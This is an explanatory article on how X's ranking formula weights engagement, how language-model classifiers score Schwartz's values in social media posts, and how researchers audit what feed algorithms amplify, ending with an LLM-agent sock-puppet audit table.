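# Measuring the values that social media feeds promote, and letting users choose them

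## What does it mean for a feed to promote a value?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023). Early feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. On the large platforms, an algorithm now picks and orders the posts for each user, mainly by predicting whether that user will like, reply to, share or linger on each one. This is called engagement-based ranking. Much of the public argument over it concerns particular harms, such as false news or political hatred. Researchers have recently asked more broadly which human values, such as caring for others, personal success or respect for tradition, the posts near the top of a feed express, and whether the user shares those values.

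### How posts reach the top

X makes the best example, because the company has published much of its ranking code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August 2026 version, traces a single request for the For You feed, the one that the algorithm fills. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model finds others among strangers' posts by matching them to what it has learned about the user. This pool is the user's inventory. A ranking model then estimates, for each post in it, how likely this user is to like the post, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute its author and so on, about sixty predictions in all. The system multiplies every prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products:

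score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

After some adjustments, the system sorts the posts by score. Finally, it checks whether X may show the top 50, and 35 reach the screen.

The ranking model learns the probabilities from records of users' past actions, but people at the company choose the weights. Twitter published a set of weights in 2023, around the time it released its code on 31 March. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. Twitter soon revised the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost, 12.0 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for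 a reply. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer, gives the same figures for likes and replies. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* had earlier reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, so the revision seems to have halved the weight of a reply relative to a repost.

Suppose we count only likes and replies when scoring two posts. The first has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077. The second has a 2% chance of each, so it scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28. The second post scores much higher, even though the user is five times as likely to like the first.

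These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one user will take each action, so a reply that a post has already received does not count as 27 likes. Replies are also much rarer than likes, and as JOPR explains, a rare action needs a large weight for its small probability to noticeably affect the score. This is especially true of the negative weights. In the August 2026 code, a report has a weight of −234, so a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, an amount equal to most of the second post's score above.

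### What X disclosed in 2026, and what it kept back

X released new code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish it and to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a copy of X's own description of the new design, says that a single model ranks posts from both followed accounts and everyone else. The model is a neural network adapted from the language model Grok. The older system had relied on hundreds of hand-designed signals, but X's engineers wrote that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. That made the code shorter but less informative to outsiders, because whatever the system favors is now mostly encoded in a trained model. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*,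 from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also questions whether the release brought clarity, because Grok's part in setting priorities remained unclear.

The release of 13 August 2026 went a good deal further. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X added the working weights along with its code for filtering posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carries a TechCrunch report that the public code had grown 10 to 15 times larger, and that X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. In this version a like still carried 0.5. A reply carried 5, with a bonus of 15 for original posts where the author and the reader follow each other. The two posts from the earlier example fare as follows:

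| Weights | 10% like, 0.2% reply | 2% like, 2% reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.077 | 0.28 |
| August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| August 2026, mutual followers: like 0.5, reply 20 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

After computing the sum, the August code makes further adjustments, using figures that people at X also chose. JOPR describes a discount that multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and a penalty on authors who post often. An author's second candidate post keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. One low-exposure post by a small account can also be moved up to about the fifteenth slot.

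X keeps a good deal of its system private. The anonymous guide *What's missing* lists the trained weights of the live ranking model, the prompts for the Grok-based system that labels posts, the advertising auction and several cutoffs that X blanked out. Narayanan described the main difficulty for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023: without the trained models and the data behind them, nobody outside the company can work out why a certain post did or did not reach a certain user, and the company cannot release those without exposing its users' behaviour. Readers at Slashdot also objected that nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the code it publishes.

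Any published formula also goes out of date. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's running commentary on the releases, by late November 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. The treatment of viewing time has changed too. In 2023 Narayanan thought it was to Twitter's credit that the formula seemed to leave viewing time out, since people cannot help staring at some things they would never endorse. By August 2026 each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score. In October Musk said that X was developing models to predict how long users view a post and whether they read to the end, but X had not explained the rollout or how much these signals would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

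### Schwartz's nineteen values

None of these formulas includes a term for human values, but a feed may still promote some values more than others. To find out whether it does, researchers need a list of values, and they have mostly used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's.

In Schwartz's theory, a value is a broad goal that a person uses to judge what is good or bad across many situations. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) use this breadth to distinguish values from attitudes, which are about particular things. For example, a person who values following rules may, for that reason, have a negative attitude toward a certain politician, and the same value may shape their views on tax evasion and queue-jumping. Values also differ from topics, so sorting posts by topic would not separate them by value. In three posts about the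 same marathon, one runner may boast of a record time (achievement), another may be raising money for a hospice (caring), and a third may just have wanted to try something new (stimulation).

The current version of the theory has 19 values, which Schwartz arranges in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism |
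| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, resources, face (guarding one's public image) |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others), humility |
| Self-transcendence | dependability, caring, concern for equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance |

The groups form a circle in the order of the table, so the last, self-transcendence, is next to the first, openness to change. People who hold one value tend to hold its neighbours too. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, tends to prize pleasure and independence. Values on opposite sides conflict, because acting on one often gets in the way of the other. Achievement is opposite caring, and stimulation is opposite the conservation values. A few values sit on the border between groups, such as hedonism, which has something of self-enhancement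 in it. "Conservation" here means keeping things as they are; conserving wildlife comes under protecting nature.

The main reason to prefer this list to others is that its circle shows which values conflict. A ranking that moves some posts up must move others down, so designers most need to know about these conflicts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who use the list to let people re-rank their own feeds, point out that one catalogue of values, rights and duties has over 200,000 entries, and that Alexandria, an earlier library of values for feeds, draws on six value systems without recording which values conflict. They grant that other complete systems, such as Moral Foundations Theory, might work as well.

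Psychologists use the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure how much weight a person gives each value. Its current form has 57 items, three per value. Each item is a one-sentence description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale, rather than rating a value like "caring" directly. Most people rate most values fairly high, and some give high ratings throughout, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average over all items from their score for each value. For example, someone who scores 4.0 on caring with an overall average of 3.0 gets +1.0, and so is counted as giving caring a higher priority than someone who scores 5.0 with an average of 4.8, who gets +0.2. The result is an order of priorities, and a person can sincerely approve of a value that comes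 near the bottom.

### The values inside an engagement formula

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that ordinary feeds already favour some values. A ranking algorithm needs some definition of a good post to put one above another. On an engagement feed, a good post is one that the user will probably act on. Platforms then test changes to the formula by whether they raise measures such as the number of people who open the app each day. Bernstein and colleagues argue that these criteria all concern the individual's own experience, and that the values behind them are personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Effects on a community or a democracy are left out unless someone adds them. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (Stanford HAI, 2023), the group's shorter version for general readers, denies outright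 that a neutral feed exists.

A platform might answer that it only passes on what users choose. But users do not choose the weights. Give likes and replies a weight of 1 each, and the first post in the example above scores 0.102, the second 0.04, and their order flips without any change in what the user is likely to do. If posts that express caring tend to collect likes while posts that express dominance tend to collect replies, whoever sets the reply weight also settles which of the two values rises, perhaps without knowing it. (Which values replies actually favour on X is something audits have since measured, and their results come later.)

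Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that platforms consider more than engagement. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and used the answers to rank down clickbait that people clicked on but disliked. But they think such fixes are piecemeal and sometimes abandoned under pressure. Facebook tried ranking down posts that its users judged "bad for the world", then cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Its attempt to reward conversation between friends spread more misinformation.

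The argument has a gap, though, if it is read as a claim about what posts say. A formula can serve a reader's appetite for stimulation with posts that express a different value. A furious post about people who ignore the rules may be thrilling to read, but in Schwartz's terms it expresses conformity. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues make the stronger claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty, which may be true but does not follow from the formula. It depends on which posts earn which reactions, and only a count of the values in real posts can settle it.

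### Present, amplified and held

Such a count can be confusing, because "the feed promotes achievement" can mean several things. Strictly, a feed promotes a value only when it shows that value more often, or higher up, than a stated baseline would. Suppose 30 of the first 100 posts in someone's For You feed express achievement. The value is present, but whether the algorithm has amplified it depends on its share of the inventory. If that share is also 30%, the ranking has not changed it. If it is 10%, the ranking has tripled it. If it is 60%, the ranking has halved it, although the user still sees many posts about achievement and may well blame the algorithm.

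Neither figure measures whether the user holds the value. Bernstein and colleagues give a reason to doubt that amplification reveals this, even though the algorithm learns from the user's own behaviour. People in the United States value positive emotions over negative ones and mostly post positive things, yet they are more influenced by angry, disgusted and fearful posts and more likely to share them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that such posts may attract attention because they offend against the reader's values. If so, a reply can be a sign that a post has violated a value the user holds, and a model that counts replies in a post's favour will show the user more posts like it. It is safer to ask people what they value, for instance with the PVQ.

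Ranking also cannot promote a value that is missing from the inventory. A user who cares most about protecting nature, but follows nobody who writes about it, depends on the retrieval model to find such posts from accounts they don't follow. This makes it hard to choose a baseline on X, because an algorithm helps select the inventory before any scoring begins. An audit that compares the feed with the inventory measures the effect of the ranking formula but misses the effect of the retrieval model.

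## How can the values expressed in a post be measured?

An audit that compares a feed with its inventory needs value scores for every post in both, which can mean hundreds of thousands of posts. Paying people to score them all would cost too much, so researchers have a language model do most of the scoring. They choose a value system, define each value, and have both people and the model label the same sample of posts. If the model's labels match people's closely enough, the model scores the rest.

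### From a definition to a number

Most of the work on X uses Schwartz's 19 values. Some other classifiers use his earlier list of ten, which merges several of the 19. For example, "benevolence" combines caring and dependability, and "universalism" combines equality, tolerance and protecting nature. The definitions are short; Jahanbakhsh and colleagues define tradition for their model as "maintaining and preserving cultural, family, or religious traditions". They also renamed some values with the help of a cultural psychologist, so users see "reputation" instead of "face" and "power" instead of "dominance".

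Their classifier is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its prompt contains the definitions, two posts that the researchers scored by hand, and the new post with its images and link descriptions. GPT-4o returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values. A 1 means the post supports the value slightly, and a 6 means it does so strongly. A 0 means the value is absent or the post contradicts it.

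Take an invented post: "Taught the girls next door to make my grandmother's dumplings tonight. Their mum's still in hospital and they needed feeding." Reasonable scores would be:

| Value | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5 | The author looks after a neighbour's children |
| Tradition | 5 | The author passes on a family recipe |
| Dependability | 3 | The neighbour can rely on the author |
| Hedonism | 1 | Dumplings are a small pleasure |
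| The other 15 values | 0 | Nothing in the post supports them |

Someone else might well give caring a 6, or find some humility in the post. Even the scores the researchers assigned by hand are open to argument. One of their two examples is a post by someone filming in a war zone, who describes people shot while carrying white flags. The researchers gave it 6 for caring and 5 for equality. A protest against cruelty thus counts as support for caring, so a feed that scores high on caring could contain a lot of war reporting. They gave the same post 0 for personal security, although its author mentions being in danger.

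### Posts that ignore a value and posts that attack it

Two more invented posts both get 0 for tradition. One gives the time of a late bus. The other calls family recipes a trick for keeping women in the kitchen and tells readers to throw them out. No weight that a user puts on tradition can separate these posts, so someone who wants to see fewer attacks on tradition has no direct way to ask for that.

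Giving a zero both to posts that attack a value and to posts unrelated to it can also make an audit miss differences between feeds. Suppose that 10 of the 100 posts in a feed score 4 for tradition and the other 90 are unrelated to it. In a second feed, 10 posts also score 4, but 40 of the others attack tradition. Both feeds average 0.4, so the audit shows no difference. If each attack counted as −4, the second feed would average −1.2. Part of the difference does appear in the scores for other values, since a post that attacks one value often supports another. The post against family recipes, for example, would probably score for self-direction. But the audit would not show whether self-direction had risen because of attacks on tradition or because of posts about learning the guitar.

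Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, avoid this problem by training two classifiers for Reddit, a site made up of topical forums called subreddits. The relevance classifier estimates the probability that a text expresses each of the ten values, whether for or against. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the stance classifier scores the text from −1 (against the value) to +1 (in favour); otherwise the stance is left blank. They ran both classifiers on nine million posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. Those in r/atheism often discussed tradition and generally opposed it. A scale that records only support could give r/atheism a similar score for tradition to r/crystalgrowing, where hardly any values come up.

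Stance is hard to judge, though. When two annotators labelled 200 Reddit texts for stance, their kappa was 0.47. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final set of labels, against which the stance classifier reached an F1 of 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. For relevance, three annotators ranked sets of three texts by how closely each related to a value. Their rankings correlated at 0.63 with one another, and the classifier's correlated at 0.51 with their average. This test was easier than ordinary use because each set contained one text that the classifier rated high, one medium and one low.

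Some of the Reddit results also look wrong. The stance classifier labels r/religion and r/monarchism as against tradition too. Perhaps their members complain about particular customs, but a classifier trained on other kinds of text, such as written arguments, may misclassify their posts.

Later work has tried other scales. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, has a language model rate each value from 1 (the person shows its inverse) to 5. In a pilot version, the model had no way to mark a value as undiscussed, and it gave such values artificially low ratings. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has a model first list the values present in a text, then label the stance toward each as +1, 0 or −1. Two human annotators who followed the same procedure agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 once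 they added stance. A feed could use either method, though the main drawback would be a longer prompt or a second pass over every post.

### How far people agree

A check against human labels assumes that the humans roughly agree. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on posts from real feeds. In May 2024, 281 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected 265,442 posts from their For You and Following feeds. The researchers dropped posts that were private, unsuitable for raters or hard to understand, and used GPT-4o to find enough examples of the rarer values. Then 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations on 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

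The raters practised on four made-up posts, then had to get at least two of four test posts right to continue. To save time, they first decided whether a post expressed a broad group of values, such as self-transcendence, and rated the specific values in that group, such as caring and tolerance, only if it did.

For each post, the researchers compared the order in which two people had ranked the 19 values, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between two people averaged 0.201. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of all the other raters was a little higher, at 0.260. GPT-4o, without training on the task, had a correlation of 0.165 with individual people, so people agreed with it less than they agreed with one another.

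These figures overstate the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues explain. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each give a single 1 and eighteen 0s, but choose different values for the 1, their correlation is slightly below zero, even though they gave 17 of the 19 values the same score. If both give all 0s, the correlation is undefined, so their perfect agreement is left out of the average. The tree may have added to the problem, because a rater who rejected a whole group gave 0 to everything in it.

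Still, people did read the posts differently. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters thought it strongly expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took it as a reminder not to judge others too quickly. Another post described an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about gratitude to those who help us, and another thought it was about the player's success.

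For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value themselves predicted how readily they found it in posts. Republican raters were also more likely to find certain values, including hedonism, humility and protecting nature. More training might have narrowed some of these gaps, but it would also have taught raters to read posts less like ordinary users.

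### Predicting one person's reading

If readers differ in consistent ways, a classifier can learn the differences. Epstein and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts that raters had mostly agreed about. The correlation between its ratings and those of individual raters rose from 0.165 to 0.294, about as high as the average rating of eight or more other people would reach.

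They then adjusted the scores to each person. In a preliminary study, 51 people had rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, which gave 570 pairs of a post and a value. The researchers ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a large table of numbers, and found that 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement. They turned the pair that stood out most in each pattern into a calibration question. One question asks how much the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another asks how much it reflects pleasure. For each value, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts a person's rating from their 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's scores.

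The personalised predictions reached a correlation of 0.334, which is 66% higher than the agreement between two people and 28% higher than a person's agreement with the average of the others. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from fine-tuning, which added 0.129 to the correlation, while personalisation added 0.040. Personalisation changed the predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the values that raters disagreed about most. It improved predictions more for men and Republicans than for others.

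It is unclear how well the system would work for a newcomer, because Epstein and colleagues tested it on new posts but not on new people. The same raters could supply ratings for both training and testing, so a random forest might have learned something about particular raters, whom it could tell apart by their 25 answers. The questions also leave out seven of the 19 values, including humility, because the researchers chose pairs that divided people rather than trying to cover the whole list.

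### Nearer to the average than a person is

The teams that built re-ranking systems report better results for their models, but they mostly use a different measure, mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between two ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their classifier on about 4,500 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. Its mean absolute error was 0.95 points when compared with the average human rating, while a single rater's was 1.07 points when compared with the average of the other raters.

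Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, did a similar test for their library of 78 values, each scored as absent, weakly present or strongly present. For 12 of the values, five people labelled 30 posts each. The model's labels matched theirs on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, and its error was 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Classifier | Scale | Model's distance from average | One person's distance from average |
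|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4o, 19 values | 0 to 6 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, GPT-4o with two examples, 19 values | 0 to 6 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Kolluri and colleagues, 12 of 78 values | 0 to 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

A model can predict the average rating better than a single person can, even when people agree very little. Suppose five people rate a post for humility and give it 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The average is 2, so a model that answers 2 has no error. Each person who answered 0 or 4 is 2.5 points from the average of the other four, and the mean error over all five people is 2.0. By this measure the model is far better than a human rater, yet its answer is 2 points away from the ratings of four of the five people. The model does better because it gives a middling score, and its advantage would grow if people disagreed more.

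Errors can also be low because a value is rare. In the data of Epstein and colleagues, a single rater was only 0.41 points from the average on personal security, but people found little personal security anywhere. Even the posts that GPT-4o had scored at 4 or more for it in the initial screening averaged 0.63 from human raters, so a program that always answered 0 would have a small error too. (The classifier of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did worse than a single person on this value, with an error of 0.63 against 0.46.) The same caution applies to Alexandria's 81.2%, because a classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 80% of the time about a value that 80% of posts lack.

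A model that comes close to the average rating is still useful for auditing many feeds. Over thousands of posts, individual quirks largely cancel, and the average score approximates what a typical reader would find in the feeds. Some model errors also cancel. If the model scores every post half a point too high for achievement, the difference between the feed and the baseline stays correct. Errors that depend on the kind of post can distort that difference. If the model mistakes joking boasts for achievement and the algorithm favours jokes, the algorithm will appear to amplify achievement even if it doesn't. Epstein and colleagues found that raters strayed from the consensus about equally on posts from the For You feed and the Following feed. This is mildly reassuring for audits that compare those two feeds, although it concerns disagreement among people rather than the model's mistakes.

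Claims about a single user are less reliable. To say that someone's X feed contains too little humility, an auditor has to assume that the user and the model would recognise humility in the same posts. But people seem to recognise a value more readily when they hold it, so a user who prizes achievement may see more of it in the feed than the model detects.

### Russian posts and Western models

All of these human ratings of posts on X come from the United States, but work on Russian texts gives some idea of what happens elsewhere. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) draws on about 7.5 million public posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Removing spam and posts that seemed to express no values or politics left 1.1 million. GPT-4 labelled 20,000 of these five times each for Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers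 used the labels to train a smaller model that could score the rest cheaply.

The smaller model reproduced GPT-4's labels fairly well, with an F1 of 0.71. Its F1 against the majority view of three human experts was 0.53, the same as GPT-4's, so it had learned GPT-4's mistakes too. When the researchers merged the ten values into Schwartz's four groups, its F1 rose to 0.63, because many of the disagreements were between values that sit close together on Schwartz's circle.

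The experts' agreement depended heavily on the task. When they judged one value at a time, their average kappa was 0.30, and for conformity it was 0.09. A new set of experts, who could assign several values to the same post, reached 0.60. Agreement across five GPT-4 runs was higher (0.65) than agreement among the first experts, but the model can make the same mistake in every run.

GPT-4 erred mostly by assigning posts to openness to change. It did this with about a tenth of the posts that experts had assigned to conservation or self-transcendence. For example, when someone wrote about badly wanting to be healthy, the experts read it as a wish for security, while GPT-4 seems to have treated it as self-improvement. An audit that used such labels would overstate openness to change in every feed, especially in feeds with many posts about health or hardship.

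Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, found a similar lean in newer models. They had 20 models name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. On average, the models were right 68.3% of the time, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, was right 85.9% of the time. Half of the errors came from confusing neighbouring values. The models chose conservation and self-transcendence too rarely, and openness to change about five percentage points too often. They also mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%, so an audit could record a demand for equal rights as benevolence.

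Real posts are probably harder to label than the texts in this test. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts that two other models had given the same label, and chose the clearest of those. Even so, two people labelling the same text picked the same value just 62.4% of the time.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that language models tend to reflect Western values, so their scores may overstate the values that Western cultures prize. Their own check could not have caught this, because a bias shared by the model and the American raters would not count as an error. A Western bias could explain the lean toward openness to change in Russian texts, but neither Russian study tested this. Which values appear together also varies between countries. On VKontakte, posts that expressed universalism often expressed security and tradition too, although these are not next to universalism in Schwartz's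 circle. For example, people honoured those who fought fascism and called for the defence of the country in the same post.

Posts can also be a poor measure of a population's values. On VKontakte, the overall order of values roughly matched Russian surveys, except that stimulation ranked near the top and security near the bottom, the reverse of the survey results. Borenstein and colleagues compared Reddit posts with questionnaires from 32 countries and found no correlation on average (−0.03). Within the United States, however, they found that people in subreddits for more religious states talked more about tradition (a correlation of 0.63).

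Better prompts can fix part of the problem. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, showed that different models label the same values differently, and that repeatedly revising the prompt after studying the errors it produced brought the labels closer to those of experts. Revising prompts this way requires experts who know the language and the platform.

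### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues receives a post's text, images and links but not who wrote it, and no prompt can supply that missing information. "So proud of what we built this year" may express achievement or resources if a billionaire writes it about a company, and caring if a volunteer writes it about a food bank. For replies, the system averages the scores of all the posts in the conversation. If a post scores 6 for tradition and a reply attacking it scores 0, the reply ends up with a 3. *Value Faces* handles this better because its model reads the whole conversation but rates only one person's part in it.

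Some posts are hard even for people to understand. Before any rating began, Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard posts that would confuse outsiders, which removed 37% of the public posts they could have used. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues took their test posts from the same collection. A classifier in a live feed has to score confusing posts too, but neither team's error figures cover them.

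## How can outsiders find out what a feed algorithm amplifies?

To measure amplification, an auditor needs to compare the posts that the algorithm showed a user with those the user would have seen without it. Platforms once made it easier to collect posts in bulk, but X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Even a complete download of public posts would not show which users had seen which posts, so researchers have had to collect actual feeds from volunteers, from accounts they control or, occasionally, from the platform.

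### Amplification as a percentage

On X, the usual baseline is the Following feed with the newest posts first. Auditors compare the two feeds like this:

amplification = (average in the For You feed ÷ average in the Following feed − 1) × 100%

Suppose posts in a user's Following feed average 1.2 for tradition, on the scale from 0 to 6, and posts in the For You feed average 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the For You feed amplifies tradition by 25%. A For You average of 0.9 would give −25%, meaning that the feed de-emphasizes tradition. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a post is about politics, auditors use the share of posts that have it instead of an average.

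It helps to report the difference between the averages as well as the percentage, because a percentage can make a tiny change look large. If humility rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the formula gives 100%, compared with 25% for tradition, although humility gained only 0.02 points and tradition gained 0.3. Classifier errors can also distort the percentage. If a classifier scores every post half a point too high, tradition's averages become 1.7 and 2.0, which cuts its amplification to 18%, but the difference is still 0.3. And if attacks on a value count as negative, the baseline average can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless percentage.

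The Following feed has its own slant, because chronological order gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recorded both feeds of American Twitter users and found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological one. If those outlets write mostly about crime and war, an algorithm that only limits accounts that post often will seem to play down societal security.

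### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter began to personalise its main feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, with its nearly two million daily active accounts, to a 4% sample of the other users. Because chance decided who got which feed, the groups should have been alike in everything else. Only the platform can run such an experiment on this scale.

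Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, measured how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set. An amplification of 100% means that a user with the personalised feed was twice as likely to see one as a user without it. Between April and August 2020, they tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

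But the researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because politicians may share an audience. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10 people in chronological feeds and 20 in personalised ones, an amplification of 100% each. If the same 10 people see both politicians in chronological feeds, but each politician reaches a separate group of 20 in personalised ones, the party's reach grows from 10 to 40, or by 300%. If another party's two politicians are amplified just as much but share one audience in both kinds of feed, that party's reach grows from 10 to 20, or by only 100%. An audit of values could similarly measure either how much of a person's feed expresses tradition or how many people see any tradition at all.

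Even with random assignment, users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had shared after the algorithm showed them, which probably made the two groups look more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing during the experiment. The results for news also depended on which company rated the outlets' bias. With ratings from AllSides, tweets linking to partisan outlets on either side gained more than those linking to centrist ones, but with ratings from Ad Fontes, tweets linking to partisan left-wing outlets gained relatively little.

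The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Twitter has a new owner and has replaced the algorithm. Publishing the results also required Twitter's permission.

### Feeds from real users

Researchers without a platform's help can ask people to install a browser extension. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), with 243 users of X in late 2023, and collected over 800,000 tweets. In the first week the extension only recorded what people saw. In the second it restricted each person to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other. The algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one, but from sources that were less extreme, less in line with the user's own politics and slightly more reliable.

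The participants used their own accounts, so the algorithm could draw on their actual history. But a Chrome extension misses whatever people read in the phone app, and people who will let researchers record their browsing for pay may not be typical. An auditor also can't choose what the participants do or whom they follow.

Wang and colleagues compared feeds from different weeks, when the news may have been different. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting each person's chronological and algorithmic feeds at the same time, from 806 people in February 2023. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used Milli and colleagues' data to study which accounts had gained visibility. Most of the volunteers leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 left-leaning volunteers with the 188 who leaned right. Elon Musk appeared in the chronological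 feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whichever party the volunteer supported. But the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. This suggests that the algorithm was boosting accounts for anger and for Musk's attention, and that right-leaning accounts happened to have more of both. A statistical adjustment can't prove that, and they call their work a description of what users saw. Measurements of values need similar caution, because an algorithm that amplifies tradition by 25% may be responding to something else about the people who post about it.

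### Fake accounts and AI agents

Auditors who want more control create fake accounts, known as sock puppets. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 sock puppets on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Among posts from accounts that the puppets did not follow, right-leaning accounts benefited most. Sock puppets are cheap, and auditors can make two that differ in only one detail. But most follow a simple script, such as liking every third post, and a feed algorithm may treat them differently from real people.

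In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on election day. Each account represented one of 14 invented Americans, whose age, education, politics and other traits came from census data and Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o read every post in character and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in each feed, and recorded over 200,000 views of posts.

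The table shows the share of each kind of post in the two feeds, and the amplification for accounts simulating left-leaning and right-leaning users. The For You shares can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Kind of post | Following | For You | Amplification | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
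| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

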